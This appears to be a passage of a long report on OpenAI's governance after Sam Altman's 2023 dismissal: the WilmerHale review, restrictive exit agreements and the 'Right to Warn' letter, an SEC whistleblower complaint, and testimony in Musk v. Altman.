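Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and possibly other investors, had offered to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. The sale went ahead after he came back.

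The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI and a reason not to follow him to Microsoft, because the shares they hoped to sell might have become worthless if they did. Some of those who signed may therefore have been bluffing. The directors could not safely test this, because they would have learned who was serious only when people left.

OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the staff had supported Altman out of commitment to the mission. Former employees disputed this, citing financial incentives and internal distrust, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Employees could have signed the letter for the sake of the mission or the share sale, so nobody can infer their motives from the signatures alone. But the sale makes the letter poor evidence of what they thought of Altman's honesty.

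The venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI. Shontell thought their stakes could become worthless if Altman and Brockman stayed at Microsoft. Vinod Khosla had said he was prepared to back a new company led by the two men, but he could not do so while they worked at Microsoft. He also publicly urged the directors to move on, and asked whether they had given proper notice of the meeting where they voted. The investors mattered most as buyers in the share sale, because employees could lose money directly if the investors lost confidence.

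A staff walkout at Market Basket in 2014 put similar pressure on that company's directors. OpenAI's staff did not have to walk out, and Altman told them afterwards that the company had lost no employees or customers.

### Sutskever's change of side

On the Monday, Sutskever wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it, but he did not withdraw what he had said about Altman.

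At the 2026 trial, Sutskever gave a fuller reason for supporting Altman's return. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). He called his support a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. Reuters reported that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff.

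Money is another possible explanation. Sutskever held a large stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $5 billion as of November 2025. In his deposition, he said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been concerned about losing it. His lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth then, so outsiders cannot judge how much he stood to lose. His own explanation does at least fit his later statement to the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". He would have had little reason to say that if he had changed sides in 2023 because he thought Altman was innocent.

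He therefore reversed his position because of the consequences he expected. In October he had thought that OpenAI would be better off without Altman, but by 20 November he thought the company might not survive.

### The talks with Anthropic

That same weekend, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of the combined company. This could have made Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

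The details come from Sutskever, who testified that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a call on the Saturday or Sunday. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive, but could not say definitively whether anyone had argued for it. The talks ended very quickly because of the obstacles, which he could not identify. At the trial he confirmed the talks and said, more mildly, that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

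Microsoft may have been an obstacle. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, which committed OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that came close to building safe artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei had pressed for that clause, but according to Tech Brew's description of his notes, he learned in 2019 that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger made under it. It is unclear whether the veto would have covered the 2023 proposal.

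These talks came after the vote, so they do little to support the hint by OpenAI's lawyer that ties to Anthropic motivated the dismissal. They are better evidence that the directors had no settled plan for who should run OpenAI. Within three days, the directors had appointed Murati, discussed giving control to Anthropic's leaders and then appointed Shear. This was unlikely to reassure staff, who were already worried about the company's survival.

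### The WilmerHale review

The new board gave the review to a special committee of two, Taylor and Summers. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 hired WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the end of the review on 8 March 2024 and published a summary released by the committee.

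WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to the dismissal. According to the summary, the directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems. They were not acting on worries about the company's finances, how fast it was developing AI, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. The lawyers criticised the directors for acting hastily and without a full inquiry, but accepted that they had acted within their broad discretion. The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

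The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and expressed full confidence in both men. Altman regained his seat on the board. Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The written summary leaves out this significant finding in the former directors' favour.

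OpenAI published only its own short summary of what its lawyers concluded, not the evidence. The summary does not list the incidents the lawyers examined, describe what witnesses told them about Altman or state whether he had misled the directors on any particular occasion.

There may have been no full report to publish. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report, but Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, states that the review produced no written report. OpenAI's summary fits the later account better, since it mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times. A reporter could easily have mistaken a final briefing for the delivery of a written report.

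Companies sometimes prefer spoken findings because an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain written ones. But a director who joins later cannot read the lawyers' reasoning and has to rely on what colleagues remember. If the New Yorker is right, the document that Toner and McCauley asked OpenAI to publish in May 2024 did not exist.

### Did the review clear Altman?

Much of the press reported that the review had cleared Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) said so in its headline, but its opening sentence was more careful, reporting that the review had cleared him of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". There is a reasonable case for the headline too. The lawyers had far more evidence than the old directors had collected, and one might expect them to have called for Altman's removal if they had found that he repeatedly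 lied to the board. Taylor and Summers also continued to back him after learning the findings.

A board is almost never obliged to dismiss its chief executive. It can keep one who has been evasive, or even dishonest, because the alternatives look worse. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal therefore does not show whether he was honest throughout or misled the directors several times.

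WilmerHale found that the board's statement of 17 November was accurate. This confirms that the directors gave their real reasons for dismissing Altman, but it does not establish that those reasons were correct, as some of his critics assume.

The committee's position gives reason to be cautious about its support for Altman. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and Hetzner reported that observers considered them friendlier to investors than the directors they replaced. A recommendation to remove Altman again would have risked a second staff revolt a few months after the first. None of this shows that Taylor and Summers influenced WilmerHale's findings. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he also said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

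The narrower reading fits the published text better. WilmerHale found that the old directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but handled it badly, and that his conduct did not require them to dismiss him. The summary leaves open whether he had deceived them, which was the main charge in the memo.

### What the new board changed

OpenAI announced several reforms alongside the summary. The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. It created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and added committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

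Some of these changes addressed weaknesses. With a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, for instance, the directors might have learned sooner that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The hotline gave ordinary staff a formal way to report concerns without having to know a director.

It is harder to see how the hotline would have helped Sutskever. His complaint was about Altman, the chief executive, and he had gone privately to the independent directors to keep Altman from learning of it. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would receive a report about Altman, or whether he would be kept from seeing it.

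## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

When OpenAI announced its whistleblower hotline in March 2024, it was also asking people who resigned to promise never to disparage it, and warning that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. These terms became public on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew most of them within a week. That summer, current and former AI company staff published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn about risks, and at least one whistleblower complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

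### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay as equity units in a holding company. Under the usual schedule, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees in Silicon Valley normally expect to keep vested equity, just as they would keep wages already paid.

In a letter to a departing employee, OpenAI (2024) required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days in order to keep those units. Employers often offer severance pay in return for a release, but OpenAI offered only to let the employee keep units that had already vested.

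Besides a promise not to sue, the release contained a promise not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The non-disparagement promise had exceptions for some labour rights and for legal orders, but none for true criticism, and it had no end date. The employee could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. An employee who signed could therefore still lose the equity over a critical remark made years later.

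The secrecy also hid the terms from current employees, since former colleagues could not warn them. Outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

Although the letter allowed 60 days to sign the release, the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven. Vox obtained emails in which departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. An OpenAI representative told one that the company required a signature within seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

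OpenAI's authority for the threat came from the agreement governing the holding company, Aestas, LLC (2023). Under that agreement, anyone who left and did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost their units. The agreement did not mention disparagement, but it required the release to be in a form acceptable to the company, and OpenAI evidently used this requirement to add the non-disparagement promise.

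The agreement also gave OpenAI control over sales of equity. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organised or approved. The company's manager decided who could take part. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be unable to sell it in future tender offers. He would have kept equity worth a lot on paper but had no way to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

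### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He did not sign the release. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user simeon_c suggested that charitable funders compensate him, and asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

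Suppose a family in this position has $1 million, including $850,000 in OpenAI units. The employee can sign and keep everything but never disparage the company, or refuse and remain free to criticise it but expect to have $150,000 left. Kokotajlo refused to sign before he knew what he wanted to say. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, and admitted to being a bit scared of media attention.

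Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He could give his opinion of OpenAI's leaders and discuss anything already public, but he could not freely reveal what he had learned at work.

Kokotajlo did not lose the units in the end. According to simeon_c, press coverage pushed OpenAI to give them back, while OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts may be roughly right, since Kokotajlo could have believed the units were gone before OpenAI had formally cancelled anything. Vox found that most former employees gave in and signed, so the threat worked even if OpenAI never carried it out.

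### What Altman said he knew

Piper first reported on OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

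Vox then published documents that several executives, including Altman, had signed.

| Document | What it did | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company agreement, April 2023 | Cancelled vested units if a leaver did not sign a release within 60 days, and let the manager decide who could sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Letter to a departing employee, 2024 | Told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Diane Yoon, head of human resources, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel |
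| General release, 2024 | Imposed the ban on disparagement, the secrecy and the seven-day limit | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the threat. His signature appears three times on the holding company agreement, once for its manager and twice on behalf of its members. But the clause that cancels units is on page 51 of a dense legal text, and chief executives routinely sign agreements they have not read closely. The signatures prove that he approved the terms, but not that he had noticed them. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

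Kwon's account is harder to accept. He was the company's general counsel, and the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI's representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring, around the time the team was supposedly correcting the problem.

Altman's apology also did not mention the threat to exclude a former employee from future equity sales. His statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity was consistent with the available evidence, but anyone reading only the apology would have underestimated what former staff had to fear. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

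### How OpenAI released its former staff

Altman first told former employees who were worried about an old agreement that they could contact him and he would fix it. This was not much use to someone afraid of OpenAI's leaders. On 22 May he, Kwon and Lightcap took questions at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees and promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce their promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff, as NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and apologised for changing the language so late. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

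OpenAI says it had already begun revising the papers, and Kwon's message to staff supports this. But the terms had been in place for about five years, and OpenAI released people from them six days after the first article. At a minimum, publicity made the company act faster and go further than it had planned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post written soon afterwards, estimated from a list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released. The estimate is rough, since the list was incomplete and several people on it replied that they had never signed. The post invited former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

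Former employees who commented on the post explained why the number was so low. One wanted to announce his release but realised he was still forbidden to acknowledge the agreement, so he asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and received it. Some emails said OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while others covered only disparagement and recruiting. Another former employee, who had moved to the AI evaluation group METR, questioned whether an email had legal force when the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

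The same person doubted that the non-disparagement clause had been the main obstacle to criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover anything learned inside a company. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as the fear that a company would stop collaborating on research or make life harder for friends who work there, and said many researchers prefer to be neutral experts. If she is right, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause, its most unusual restriction, but left more important ones in place.

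### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was one of seven who gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

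The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, but have only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since partly addressed this gap in protection. Some signatories also feared retaliation. OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring, saying he had leaked information, though he said it was because he had warned the board about security.

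They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
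4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first principle by releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Its hotline only partly met the second, because the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A description of a weakness in a model's safeguards could help someone exploit it, and details of how a company trains its models could help a competitor or a hostile government. An employee may also misunderstand what they have seen, and nobody can take back a public disclosure.

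The signatories agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous process within the company and with regulators, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. This order is reasonable, but it does not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The company can always call its own process adequate, but leaving the decision to the employee means one person's mistaken judgement could expose something dangerous.

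OpenAI's exit papers illustrate why the letter's signatories wanted limits on confidentiality. The release defined "proprietary information" to include policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices as well as trade secrets. An employee who revealed that OpenAI had skipped a safety test could have broken the confidentiality term without telling competitors anything useful. The letter's exception for intellectual property is narrower, so a company could apply it and still let staff discuss most safety failures.

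Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness while offering few details. The lack of detail is a fair reason not to treat the letter as evidence that any particular system was dangerous. But confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from sharing many of those details, and they were asking for the freedom to share them.

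### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers, wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler about a complaint against OpenAI. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and published it on 13 July. The complaint itself is confidential.

It relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore violate the rule through the wording of its contracts, even if it never sues anyone.

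*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, KKC, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC. The other three allegations are that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the unlawful agreements secret, and give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers. Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure term, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement.

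The 2024 release supports some of these allegations better than others. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported Kohn's claim that the agreements barred employees from communicating with the SEC about violations. The release's fifth paragraph, however, let employees file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information. But the release left employees' earlier confidentiality agreements in force, and the complaint may rest on those or on other versions of the release. An employee with a week to sign and no lawyer could also have missed the exception among 25 paragraphs.

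The allegation about awards has more support. By signing, employees agreed to waive any "monetary or other recovery" if a government agency pursued a claim on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that this did not cover SEC awards, since the SEC pays those itself. But a former employee could reasonably have thought the waiver covered awards, and would then have had less reason to report.

Kohn presented the complaint as a matter of AI safety, but the rule covers only possible violations of securities law. Even if the complaint had succeeded completely, an employee worried about a dangerous model would generally have had to show that OpenAI had also misled investors in order to be protected.

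On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley, a longstanding critic of restrictive non-disclosure agreements, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. He requested the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation of the company in that period. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's twice in July, and he set a deadline of 15 August. The SEC normally keeps its investigations private unless they lead to a public case, so asking OpenAI was a sensible way to find out whether it had been investigated.

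OpenAI announced the end of its non-disparagement clause more than a month before Kohn wrote to Gensler, so any action the SEC took on the complaint was not the reason for the change.

### What people said when they resigned

Jan Leike criticised OpenAI publicly while the old terms were still in place. He and Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, days after resigning, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's supply over four years.

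Leike gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how far OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more work to do. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and reassigned some of its members. It announced a safety and security committee that month, but did not restore a separate team with the resources Leike had wanted.

Kokotajlo, who had kept his freedom to speak, gave more detail in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained, and described a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about its risks. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He did not know why each person had left, but thought they had given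 up individually. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial.

OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work after these warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that the company lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Later in 2026 it placed its safety teams under a vice-president who also oversees research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models. Critics replied that a team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Both effects are possible, but the change left safety staff with less independence to challenge research leaders.

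Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote of "deep reservations" and a potential for manipulating users, according to the radio station KFGO. Unlike Leike, she objected to a particular commercial decision, which readers could judge without confidential information. Forty-two state attorneys general later subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, among other subjects, though The Next Web does not connect their investigation to her essay.

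KFGO also reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Someone who criticises a company in a resignation essay no longer risks dismissal.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. His post announcing it had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In it he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would push companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. His warning concerned the industry's direction and did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of hiding anything.

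Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would only begin to vest at six. He lost it under an ordinary vesting rule, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take equity that people had already earned. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes it less likely that the warning was marketing. However, he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival.

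## Depositions and testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public much of the evidence about Altman's 2023 dismissal, which neither the directors who dismissed him nor the lawyers who reviewed the dismissal had published. Musk sued in a state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in a federal court in August. The suit let his lawyers demand internal documents and question former directors and executives under oath. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether Altman had been honest with his board.

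### How a lawsuit compels answers

A company can refuse to show internal memos to an employee or a journalist, but it has much less choice in a federal lawsuit. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena outsiders such as Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was not a defendant. Anyone who resists risks a court order, and then a penalty for disobeying it. Parties and witnesses may withhold private communications with their lawyers, and can ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The public usually sees a document only when someone files it openly with the court or shows it at trial.

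Discovery also depends on asking for the right documents. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, they did not have his second memo, which was about Brockman. One of them, Steven Molo, asked whether any version of it still existed, and Sutskever said his lawyers had a copy. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to reveal anything his lawyers had told him about who else had one, because such conversations are privileged.

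At the end of the day's questioning, Molo complained that Sutskever's lawyer, Agnolucci, had withheld a memo he had only just learned about. She replied that press reports and one of Molo's exhibits mentioned it, that the two sides had negotiated at length over what she would hand over, and that his team had never asked for it. Molo wanted to question Sutskever again once he had the memo, but Agnolucci refused to bring her client back. Molo said he would take it up with the court.

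If Agnolucci was right, she had no duty to volunteer the memo. Outsiders to a lawsuit have to hand over only what a subpoena covers, whereas an executive has to tell the board what it would want to know without being asked. In this respect, a lawsuit is a poor substitute for candour, because the lawyers must already know enough to ask.

At a deposition, the witness has to answer aloud, usually with no judge in the room. Federal rules normally limit questioning to one day of seven hours. The witness's lawyer can object, but the witness generally has to answer anyway, and the judge decides later whether to admit the answer. Agnolucci objected to dozens of questions that Sutskever then answered. The court reporter once stopped recording because the lawyers were talking over each other.

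A lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to protect a privilege, enforce a court-ordered limit, or ask the court to stop abusive questioning. Agnolucci nevertheless refused to let Sutskever say what his OpenAI shares were worth, mainly on grounds of relevance and privacy. She also blocked a question about who was paying his legal fees, but later let him answer. He disclosed the value of his shares in open court seven months later.

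Cross-examination at trial puts more pressure on a witness than a deposition does, because the opposing lawyer asks the questions in front of the people who will decide the case. The lawyer may ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer, and can confront witnesses with their emails and earlier testimony, so a witness who changes an answer has to explain the old one.

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under the main federal statute. Prosecutors must prove that the witness wilfully said something material that they did not believe to be true. They seldom bring such cases over testimony in civil lawsuits, and a witness's claim not to remember something is hard to disprove.

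A misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have pressed for a direct answer. The threat of a perjury charge therefore discourages outright lies more than answers that are true but misleading.

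### The claims and the trial

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He said he did so on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a business for their own benefit. By the time of the trial, the remaining claims against them and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He had dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

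Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *'Are you completely trustworthy?'* that Musk asked the judge to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their board positions, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit arm. OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever. It said Musk, who had since founded its competitor xAI, sued only after failing to get control of OpenAI.

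Altman's 2023 dismissal came up repeatedly because a magistrate judge had ruled it relevant and because Altman was a central witness to what the founders had agreed. If jurors thought he had lied to his board, they might also doubt his account of the founders' early conversations. But Musk could have won on both claims without proving that Altman misled the directors in 2023.

Some of the accusations came from people who spoke voluntarily. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief opposing the company's move away from its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. But signing such a brief does not expose people to questions from the other side.

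The trial began on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and nine jurors. The jury was advisory, so she could accept or reject its verdict. RTÉ reported that she would decide the remedies if the jurors found the defendants liable.

### What the former insiders said

Jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May. She said that Altman had not always been candid with her. She also testified that he sowed distrust among senior executives and was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports this as a description of Musk, probably by mistake, since other reports name Altman. Murati said that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the leadership crisis, and acknowledged that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive, according to AI Law Wiki.

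Murati therefore supported the directors' view of Altman's conduct but not their decision to dismiss him. This helps explain why she tried to rehire him within days, even though she had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Her criticism is also more believable because she made it without defending the dismissal.

Her complaints were mostly about disorder among the executives, but the memo's allegation that Altman misled her about a safety review is hard to classify as either disorder or a safety problem. If executives cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about a colleague's view of a safety review, the review may fail even if nobody intends to release a dangerous model.

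McCauley had said much less in public than Toner, so her sworn account was one of the more useful additions to the public record. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, as quoted by Futurism. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that jurors also heard that Altman's conduct had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". McCauley and Toner had already attributed that phrase to senior OpenAI leaders in a May 2024 article for The Economist.

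Toner, also on video, largely repeated under oath what she had said in 2024. Neither she nor McCauley appears to have produced a document while testifying that proved a specific lie to the board. Their testimony mainly made it harder to argue that the directors had invented their reasons afterwards.

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and again confirmed the memo's main charge. He also said that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which the company's lawyers welcomed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." Ortutay and O'Brien reported his comment that Musk's early push for a controlling stake had "felt aggressive". His testimony helped Musk's attack on Altman's honesty but damaged Musk's main claim, which is some reason to think that he was not tailoring his evidence to either side.

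Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He and Altman maintained throughout the trial that OpenAI had needed a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power.

The clearest evidence of Brockman's doubts about Altman dates from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over who would run that subsidiary. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had been unable to trust his judgements during the negotiations. They asked whether artificial general intelligence was "truly your primary motivation" and how it affected his political goals. When asked about those goals in court, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

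In the message, two of Altman's closest colleagues questioned his motives six years before his dismissal, though the subject was a negotiation, not information he owed the board. Brockman evidently came to trust Altman again, since he resigned in protest when the directors removed him.

### Altman under cross-examination

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo first asked, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). News reports differ slightly on the exact words, and WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* presents its version as the best the magazine could capture.

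Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. This was a weak answer, because even if he had missed their testimony, he could have addressed Toner's main examples, which had been public for two years.

Altman was more direct about his dismissal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he spoke of "misunderstandings", Gold and colleagues reported. He refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed their decision to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

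Altman's denial concerns only his intentions. It is compatible with much of what Toner described, including the launch of ChatGPT and the ownership of the Startup Fund, because an executive can breach the duty to inform the board without meaning to deceive anyone.

Altman also gave new evidence about his return, testifying that he was willing to go back only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He did not get all of this, since D'Angelo stayed. His testimony is another reason to be cautious about the new directors' endorsement of him, although it does not show that he wanted a board that would never object.

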